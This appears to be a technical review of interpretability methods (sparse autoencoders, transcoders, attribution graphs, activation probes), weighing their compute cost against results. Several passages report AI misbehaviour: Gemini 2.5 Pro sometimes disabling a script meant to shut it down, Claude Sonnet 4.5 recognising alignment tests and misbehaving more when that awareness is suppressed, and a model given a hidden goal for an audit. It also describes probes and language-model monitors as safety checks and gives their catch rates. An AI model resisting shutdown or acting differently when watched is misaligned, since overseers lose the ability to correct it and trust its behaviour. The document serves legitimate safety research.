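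Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute for training the sparse autoencoders at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. The true share is lower, because the Gemma figure leaves out the compute that a larger model used to produce some of Gemma's training signal. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which it compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the models again for another round of training.

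The 15% covers more than 400 SAEs for several models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. An audit of one model would need far fewer. One dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, has about 940 million parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 25 H100-hours. This estimate can be checked against a timing by Lieberum and colleagues, who measured 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, the same job would take about a day.

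| Work on Gemma 2 9B | H100-hours | Share of its training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Running 8 billion tokens through the model | 80 | 0.03% |
| Training one dictionary of 131,072 latents | 25 | 0.01% |
| Dictionaries for three layers, including the run | 155 | 0.07% |
| The whole Gemma Scope suite, all models | about 35,000 | about 15% |

The first three rows are estimates based on the rules for counting FLOPs. The last row converts Lieberum and colleagues' figure of just over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. A real project would also need trial runs to choose settings, but even ten times the compute in the third row would be under 1%.

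Gemma Scope 2 required 110 petabytes of stored data, about five times as much as the first suite. It covers the base and chat versions of five sizes of Gemma 3, and includes transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

Google DeepMind saved compute by training dictionaries on the base models and then briefly fine-tuning them for the chat models, instead of training new ones. It also started training its multi-layer tools from the finished single-layer dictionaries. Its code skipped inactive latents, so the compute for these tools grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square.

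### Tests against simple baselines

By early 2025, researchers were asking whether SAEs could do anything that simpler methods couldn't. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on detecting harmful requests. They had expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so work better on new kinds of prompts.

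The training set had 4,046 examples, and a harder test set had 3,850, with different datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents matched the probe on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe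 trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the raw activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 classification datasets, focusing on conditions where SAEs might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and new kinds of data. SAE-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard classifiers brought no consistent improvement. An earlier version of the work had been more favourable to SAEs, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* the team described its new results as "substantially more negative". Two members of Google DeepMind's team were co-authors, so this isn't entirely independent confirmation.

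AxBench, published in January 2025 by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared SAEs with other methods at steering and at detecting concepts. It used 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with SAE latents scored under 0.2. SAEs also did worse than simple methods at detecting the concepts. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later showed that the choice of latents was part of the problem. Some latents respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output, and leaving these out made SAE steering two to three times better.

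SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Laboratories had been spending compute to improve the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, but the SAEs that did better on these were not reliably better at practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping concepts separate.

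A more basic doubt is whether training finds real concepts at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions did nearly as well or slightly better, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. They conclude that current tests can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. This also weakens positive results that rely on those tests.

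### The case for SAEs as a discovery tool

Most of these tests start with a concept that the researcher has already chosen and labelled, which favours probes. One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for that job. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the dataset, and an SAE that found the model's version would score worse than the probe even though it described the model correctly. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

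SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data, though they hadn't planned to use them for this. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, and the team found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. A classifier could therefore score well by checking the punctuation. They corrected the data before training any classifiers, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. However, Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws by looking at the passages that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

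A similar pattern appears in auditing. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers used SAEs to find a goal that their colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. But the data the researchers could search included some of the documents used to train in the goal, and searching the text by meaning also worked well.

The best practical result for SAEs comes from detecting personal information in customers' messages. In a project by the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten, Nam Nguyen and colleagues had to train classifiers on synthetic messages for privacy reasons and then use them on real ones. SAE-based classifiers performed better than the alternatives after this change, although Google DeepMind's team points out that they performed worse on English-only data. Anthropic researchers, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, also found a slight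 advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who replied to Smith and colleagues, doubted that most of the value of interpretability lies in unexpected discoveries, and put the share at about 35%. He was more interested in cases where no dataset can isolate what needs to be removed. With SHIFT, he and his colleagues had removed gender from a classifier of people's professions without any examples labelled by gender. Someone later got good results on the same task by deleting gendered words. Marks accepted this as evidence that the task was easier than he had thought, but not as an answer to the general argument. Another commenter asked whether the problem would ever come up in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data.

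### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider change of direction. The team had been aiming for a near-complete account of how neural networks work. It now picks a concrete problem related to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on a task with a checkable result. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest method that might work, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering or training a probe, and trying more complicated methods only after these fail.

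Two examples support the advice. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its existing alignment tests, but that it often recognised them as tests. Its researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs didn't beat it. (The direction might itself have contained something related to misbehaviour, a possibility that the Google team mentions but thinks unlikely.)

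In the other example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team began with the model's written reasoning because more elaborate methods that use the model's internals were expensive at that scale. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused about whether to prioritize finishing its task or allowing the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and the team did not investigate further.

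The team is critical of its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how low the error needed to be for any purpose. It says it learned far more from practical tasks. It now thinks SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

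The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, he wrote, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team agrees with Ngo that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. It says its members disagree about how much of it there should be, but claims that the field already has too much. A few days later, Leo Gao, who had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, published a defence of the more ambitious goal, though by then he was working on models with sparse weights rather than on SAEs.

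Practical tests are also biased towards methods that work on today's models within weeks. A method that needs years of development would fail them even if it eventually proved useful. SAEs, however, had several years of development, a great deal of compute and the attention of three leading laboratories.

### Cost or weak results?

SAEs did worse than probes in a comparison at Google DeepMind, but the compute needed to train SAEs doesn't explain the result. The team used Gemma Scope dictionaries that it had already trained, and added only some fine-tuning that took little compute.

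Google also had enough compute to train more sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It released Gemma 3 in March 2025, the same month as the negative results, so the team probably did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2 after deciding to do less SAE research. The team had stopped trying to improve the method but was still willing to use a lot of compute to apply it for other people, so researchers' time seems to have been scarcer than compute.

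Cost still affected the decision. The team's stated reason was that SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, which is a judgement about costs as well as benefits. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train acceptable SAEs, even at some loss of quality. Google DeepMind also advises researchers who already have trained cross-layer transcoders to treat them as a standard tool, regardless of their complexity, which suggests that the upfront cost is a large part of the objection to such tools.

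Suppose a probe needs 4,000 labelled prompts of 200 tokens each. Running them through Gemma 2 9B takes about 30 seconds on an H100. A single dictionary takes about 105 H100-hours, including the run to collect activations, so by this rough estimate it saves compute only if it replaces more than about 13,000 probes. Labelling the examples would usually cost more than the compute, and counting that cost lowers the break-even number. But this matters only if the dictionary's latents are about as good as the probes, and the tests suggest that they usually aren't.

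Weak results were therefore the main reason the team moved away from SAEs, and the high upfront cost made those results harder to overlook. The company could afford Gemma Scope 2, so it would probably have kept working on SAEs if they had clearly beaten probes. The team would have preferred probes for detecting harmful requests even if SAEs had cost nothing.

The rise of SAEs is also hard to explain with the cost hypothesis. By January 2025 they were the most popular method of their kind, although they were among the most expensive and nobody had yet shown that they were better at practical tasks. Smith and colleagues thought that the field had over-invested in them, which fits the fashion explanation. Compute mattered more outside the companies, where free dictionaries let university researchers study SAEs on a scale that few could have paid for. AxBench used Gemma Scope to produce its negative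 results, as did Kantamneni and Engels.

### Attempts to make training cheaper

Templeton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that SAEs could use a mixture-of-experts design. Anish Mudide and colleagues built an SAE with this design, the Switch SAE, later that year. It sends each activation to one of several smaller dictionaries, so the total number of latents can grow with little extra compute per token.

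*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes dictionaries with fewer parameters. The main test uses one layer of Pythia-70M, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. It uses 210,000 activations, which took about 40 seconds to collect on one A100. Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on about 20,000 to 80,000 times as many. A test this small can't show whether the savings would hold for a large model, where they are needed most.

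Some researchers are instead developing methods that use more compute. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different dictionaries, which casts doubt on the idea that SAEs find the model's real concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces ConSDL, which searches step by step for the best combination of latents for each activation, whereas an ordinary SAE makes a single pass through its encoder. This search accounts for about 69% of the compute in each training step, so ConSDL takes more compute to train than the SAEs it was compared with, but its dictionaries are much more consistent across training runs and have fewer unused latents.

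## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts are active at one layer, but not how the model got from one concept to the next. Researchers use transcoders and attribution graphs to try to trace those steps. These tools take even more compute to build than sparse autoencoders, and someone then has to spend hours reading the graph for each prompt.

### From one layer to all of them

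An SAE reconstructs its own input using only a few active latents. A transcoder is also sparse, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates a computation. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one changes with the input because the MLP is nonlinear. A transcoder latent reads from one fixed direction and writes to another, so its direct effect on a later latent is its activation times a fixed weight, as long as attention stays the same.

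A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. Models often repeat or strengthen the same information over many layers, and PLTs then learn a near-copy of the same latent at each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", PLTs gave a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to collapse such chains. Each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If aₖ is the list of latent values at layer k, the CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

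ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

with a separate decoder matrix W for every pair of layers. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active latents. The Anthropic team trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time.

### Building and pruning a graph

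Suppose an analyst wants to know how a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The analyst first runs the model on the prompt and records each head's attention pattern and the factors the model used to rescale its activations. The analysis holds both fixed and adds an error term wherever the CLT failed to reproduce an MLP's output. With these changes, the CLT version gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, and the direct effect of one latent on another is linear.

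The nodes of the attribution graph are the active latents at each token, the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the activity of s, and w measures how far the directions that s writes match the direction that t reads, after the fixed attention heads have moved them between tokens. The edges into a latent add up to its total input. One backward pass from t, with gradients blocked at the MLPs and the other nonlinear steps, gives all of t's incoming edges. Attribution patching uses gradients too, but there they only approximate the effect of a swap. Here the edge weights are exact for the corrected CLT version, though they may still be wrong about the original model.

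A short prompt can have millions of edges, so a pruning step removes most of them. It takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths and so on, and the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The graph for one acronym prompt shrank to 55 nodes at these settings and to 236 at a looser threshold that keeps 95% of the influence.

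A person then reads the text passages that activate each remaining latent, labels it, and groups latents with similar roles. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that Dallas latents activated Texas latents, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas latents also promoted "Austin" directly. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model, much as researchers use activation patching to verify an estimate. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

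### What a CLT costs to train

The extra cost of a CLT comes from its decoders. In a model with L layers, a set of PLTs has one decoder per layer, or L in total. In a CLT, the latents at the first layer need L decoders, those at the second need L − 1, and those at the last need one. That makes

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

decoders, which is (L + 1)/2 times as many, or about half the number of layers. Both designs have the same number of encoders, so a CLT has about (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters overall if the number of latents is equal. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the factor is about seven.

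Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT would take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs for Gemma 2 2B and 6.9 × 10^21 for Gemma 2 9B. The table also includes estimates for PLTs with the same number of latents, calculated using the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Parameters in the CLT | about 65 billion | about 400 billion |
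| H100-hours for the CLT | about 210 | about 3,844 |
| H100-hours for PLTs with as many latents | about 30 | about 360 |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the smaller model would have about 25 times as many parameters as the model itself. The larger model's CLT takes 18 times as much compute because it has more latents, more training tokens, wider activations and more layers to write to.

Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train Haiku's CLT. But that CLT had 15 times as many latents as the one in the Gemma 2 2B estimate and trained on 16 times as many tokens. If Haiku is at least as deep and wide as Gemma 2 2B and the efficiency was the same, training took at least 50,000 H100-hours.

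Ameisen and colleagues judged cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) at least as compute-efficient as per-layer transcoders (PLTs), because a CLT needs far fewer latents for the same quality. With equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. The best-known comparison favors CLTs more because both designs have 10 million latents, which means the CLT has about five times as many parameters. In that comparison, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of error terms, was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. A more lenient score that counts partial explanations barely differed, at 0.80 and 0.78.

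*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, made a fairer comparison on GPT-2. It gave PLTs four times as many latents per layer as CLTs, which made the parameter counts roughly equal. CLTs still generally did better, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

The collaboration also looked for designs that gave most of the benefit for less compute. Adding a plain linear connection to each PLT lowered its reconstruction error. This didn't clearly improve the graphs on GPT-2 but helped somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. Google DeepMind recommends this connection for its Gemma 3 transcoders. A CLT that shares decoders between layers needs no more FLOPs than PLTs with the same number of latents. With the linear connection, it did about as well as an ordinary CLT with the same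 number of parameters.

CLTs also need more memory and more data transfer between chips than PLTs, which FLOP counts don't measure. Researchers can train PLTs one layer at a time, but they have to train all of a CLT's layers together, with every decoder in memory. A university group with one machine may therefore run out of memory before it runs out of compute time. In Anthropic's setup, a CLT also required L times as much data transfer between chips as PLTs, where L is the number of layers in the model.

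### The cost of each graph

Even after a CLT is trained, each prompt needs its own attribution graph. The compute for a graph is proportional to the number of active latents, because each one needs a backward pass. Haiku's largest CLT had an average of 235 active latents per token, so a full graph for a 50-token prompt would need about 12,000 backward passes. A longer prompt has more active latents and makes each pass longer, so the total compute grows with the square of the prompt's length.

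For a 9-billion-parameter model with the same number of active latents per token, the 50-token graph would take up to about 20 seconds on an H100. A 1,000-token prompt would take over two hours. A 10,000-token transcript would take about 235 H100-hours, which is more than the estimate for training the whole CLT for Gemma 2 2B. These are upper limits, since the backward passes skip the MLPs. Memory may run out first, because the 1,000-token graph would have about 235,000 nodes, and a matrix of all their connections would have 55 billion entries.

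Ameisen and colleagues reduced this computation by starting at the output and tracing back only from the most influential latents. They still limited their main evaluation to 260 short prompts because of the compute needed to generate graphs.

Reading the graphs is harder to speed up. Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes "a few hours of human effort" to understand, even on prompts with only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. If each attempt takes three hours, each success takes about 12 hours of work, or somewhat less if researchers can recognise a hopeless graph early.

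At this rate, people's time soon costs more than the compute. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour and a researcher costs $100 an hour. One satisfying account then costs $1,200 in reading time, while training the CLT for Gemma 2 2B costs about $630 in compute. Training the CLT for Gemma 2 9B costs about $11,500, roughly as much as the reading time for ten such accounts. A laboratory that plans to study more than a few dozen prompts on a model of this size should worry more about the success rate than about the cost of training.

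Researchers have tried to automate the reading of attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) first cuts graphs of 600 to 5,000 latents down to between 200 and 700, based on each latent's influence on the output. It then runs related prompts with one concept changed and groups the latents that respond in similar ways. On two circuits about capital cities, the groups had an average replacement score of 0.53, according to the author's summary, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. The test was very small, and researchers already knew the answer to the task. Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic grouping, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

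### What outsiders could afford

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for generating attribution graphs, two months after the original papers. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the work. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so tracing takes about as much memory as running the model. Gemma 2 2B fits on Google Colab's free GPU.

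The library lets outsiders reproduce some of Anthropic's results. Hanna and colleagues used a CLT with 2.5 million latents to find Texas latents in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied these latents' activations by −4 and set California latents to ten times their usual values. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 44%, to "Sacramento", with 30%.

The library doesn't train transcoders, which is the step that takes the most compute. In November 2025, the CLTs available for it covered only Llama 1B and Gemma 2 2B, while PLTs were available for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind similarly trained CLTs for only the 270M and 1B models, but PLTs for every size up to 27B. Even with code that skips inactive latents, it found multi-layer tools "much more costly" to train than single-layer ones. The number of parameters in a CLT also still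 grows with the square of the number of layers. A CLT for the 27B model, with as many latents at each layer as Google's larger PLTs, would have about 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion in all of Gemma Scope 2.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) gave academic groups an open tool for training their own CLTs. They trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. They shrank the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4 by rounding each number to one byte and compressing the result. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, but the finished CLT had a replacement score of about 0.8, similar to the scores of other groups' CLTs.

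The run took 136 H100-hours, which is within a university's budget. By the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, it should have taken about 20 H100-hours at 50% efficiency, but it took nearly seven times as long, probably in part because of time spent moving data. If a run on Gemma 2 9B exceeded its estimate by the same factor, Anthropic's figure of 3,844 H100-hours would become about 26,000, enough to occupy the eight-GPU machine for more than four months.

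The availability of CLTs fits the hypothesis that compute budgets shape standard practice better than the history of SAEs did. CLTs score higher than PLTs, but public CLTs exist only for models of up to about 2 billion parameters, so people who want to trace larger open models have to use PLTs. If availability depended only on usefulness, we would expect public CLTs for those larger models too. The practical loss is limited, though, because PLTs produce the same kind of graph and are only moderately worse.

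Free tools have not led to much published research with CLTs. By 2025 users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a free website. But in 2026 Draye and colleagues still described applications of CLTs as limited, and mentioned a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers and another of multilingual models. One reason may be the shortage of CLTs for larger models. Another may be that reading the graphs takes just as many hours whether researchers download a CLT or train one.

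### Whether the graphs match the model

A CLT can predict an MLP's output correctly but compute it differently from the model. When the largest CLT for Anthropic's research model replaced all the MLPs without error correction, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were deliberately hard ones that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

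Ameisen and colleagues also removed latents one at a time and compared the effects on other latents with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which influences mattered. One layer after a change, the model and its CLT version moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew quickly over later layers. Larger CLTs were better at reconstruction but slightly worse at predicting the direction of effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. PLTs predicted direction about as well as CLTs.

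Interventions can also look more convincing than they are. When attention is fixed, suppressing a latent will almost certainly have the direct effect that the graph predicts, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. It is more informative to check whether the later steps follow, and especially whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

Anthropic's sparsity penalty gives a reason to suspect that CLTs leave out intermediate steps. Suppose a latent writes with equal strength r to k layers. The penalty depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, which is r√k. If a separate latent wrote to each layer instead, their lengths would add up to rk. Writing to 16 layers therefore counts as 4r for one latent and 16r for sixteen. The penalty also levels off as a latent becomes more active, so writing to additional layers can add almost nothing to it. If an early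 latent can predict a late result directly, training favors using that latent and dropping the steps between.

A tiny hand-built network shows that this can happen. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. It had learned a lookup table from inputs to answers. But the real network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron. PLTs trained on the same network did find the second step.

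It is less clear whether large models have the same problem. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer had over three times as many active latents as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had them spread roughly evenly. For a passage from a standard software licence, a CLT graph of Gemma 2 2B suggested pure memorisation. PLTs also found general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism here, so the PLTs could be the ones that are wrong. Google DeepMind researchers report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that the number of active latents in their transcoders generally rose through the model before dropping in the last few layers, which does not fit a general shift towards early layers. When someone training CLTs for Qwen3 changed the penalty to count each layer's decoder separately, the spread across layers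 hardly changed.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. If the model works that way, the shorter CLT graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

Other gaps affect both CLTs and PLTs. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they don't show why the model attended to one token and not another. Haiku picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it knew which option was correct. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, error terms took up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words. *The Circuits Research Landscape* adds that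 transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other research suggests that models add numbers using a helix-shaped representation, but the graphs show a collection of lookup tables.

The additional compute for a cross-layer transcoder yields shorter graphs with fewer gaps, but the evidence doesn't show that these graphs are more faithful. Someone who needs to know whether a model performs an intermediate step should at least compare the result with one from per-layer transcoders.

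### Tracing neurons instead

Researchers can also build attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, which requires no extra training. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, graphs of strongly active neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neuron circuits performed as well as SAE circuits of the same size and reproduced findings from Anthropic's work with CLTs. This suggests that some of those findings didn't depend on a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train, though matching SAEs doesn't show that neurons match CLTs.

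*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers the possible explanation that many transcoder latents closely resemble single neurons. SAEs trained on MLP outputs in Gemma 3 4B also had neuron-like latents, which made up only 4.4% of the total but accounted for 19% of all latent activity. When training started from a different random seed, 83% of the neuron-like latents appeared again, compared with 1.2% of the others. Most of what training reliably found was therefore already present in the model's neurons, which anyone with access to the model could study without training a dictionary.

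## Activation probes in deployed systems

A probe detects one thing chosen in advance, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, whereas attribution graphs are meant to show how a model reaches its answer. Anthropic and Google run probes in their commercial products, where methods that need hours of human reading per prompt could not be used.

### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

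p = σ(w · a + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so p serves as an estimated probability. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the others. For activations of 8,192 numbers, this means fitting 8,193 parameters. The single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B discussed earlier has about 940 million.

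A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine their scores. The simplest is to average them. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts:

score = Σ αₜ (w · aₜ), with αₜ = exp(q · aₜ) / Σ exp(q · aₛ),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s. Unlike attention in a transformer, this doesn't compare every token with every other, because q is fixed. The software can keep one running total for the numerator and one for the denominator, and update both as each token arrives.

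### Why probes add almost no compute

The model already computes activations to answer the user. Normally they are "used, then discarded", as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it. A probe reuses them, so the only extra work is multiplying them by w. The alternative is a second language model, which has to process the same text from the beginning.

| Work on a billion tokens | FLOPs per token | H100 time |
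|---|---|---|
| Running the main model (70 billion parameters) | 1.4 × 10^11 | 78 hours |
| Running a separate monitor (8 billion parameters) | 1.6 × 10^10 | 8.9 hours |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 × 10^6 | 2.6 seconds |
| Linear probe on one layer | 1.6 × 10^4 | 0.03 seconds |

The separate monitor takes nearly a million times as much compute as the one-layer probe. The probe times include only arithmetic, and moving the activations would probably take longer.

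These savings depend on the main model running anyway. A researcher who runs a model only to probe it needs enough compute for the whole forward pass. Developers also need serving software that passes activations to the probe. *Doomed from the Start*, a 2026 paper on using probes to stop AI agents that are likely to fail, avoided this step by replaying saved attempts, so it does not measure the overhead in live use.

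The same paper notes that fitting a linear probe takes little compute compared with generating text, but that collecting the labelled attempts can be costly. A new model has different activations, so the developer needs a new probe, but can reuse the labelled texts. Running 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each through a 70-billion-parameter model to collect the new activations takes about five H100-hours.

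### Probes against language-model monitors

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with monitors that use far more compute. They trained the probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could contribute to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the team removed any that were ambiguous or could be classified from a few giveaway words. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

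The team then tested the probes on about 6,500 examples from six other datasets, including medical transcripts and posts about mental health. It compared the probes with language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, some prompted to do the classification and others fine-tuned for it. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

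McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors. They counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations for the language models but as one for the probes. Counting both the same way halves the saving for an attention probe, which then uses about 490,000 times less compute than an 8-billion-parameter monitor. This hardly changes the conclusion.

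Despite the similar AUROC scores, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55% when thresholds were set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm. If one conversation in 10,000 is high-stakes, then among a million conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone if a false alarm directly affected users.

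Probes improved noticeably with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The team didn't give its fine-tuned language models the same extra data, so this comparison favours the probes. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), small probes on Gemma 3 27B also outperformed several language-model monitors, including GPT-4o-mini, on a test of harmful prompts.

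In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar comparison for requests about biological weapons. They trained probes and separate classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The separate classifiers used between 0.6% and 25% of the main model's compute. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, some from people paid to attack an earlier system, and the scoring emphasised low false-alarm rates.

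The best linear probes performed at least as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size, but not as well as one 9% of its size. The team listed the probes' compute as 0.1% of the main model's, but this figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. The multiplication a probe performs would take far less. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer was more accurate, about as good as a classifier 25% of the main model's size. It used 4.25% of the main model's compute, which is also an illustrative figure.

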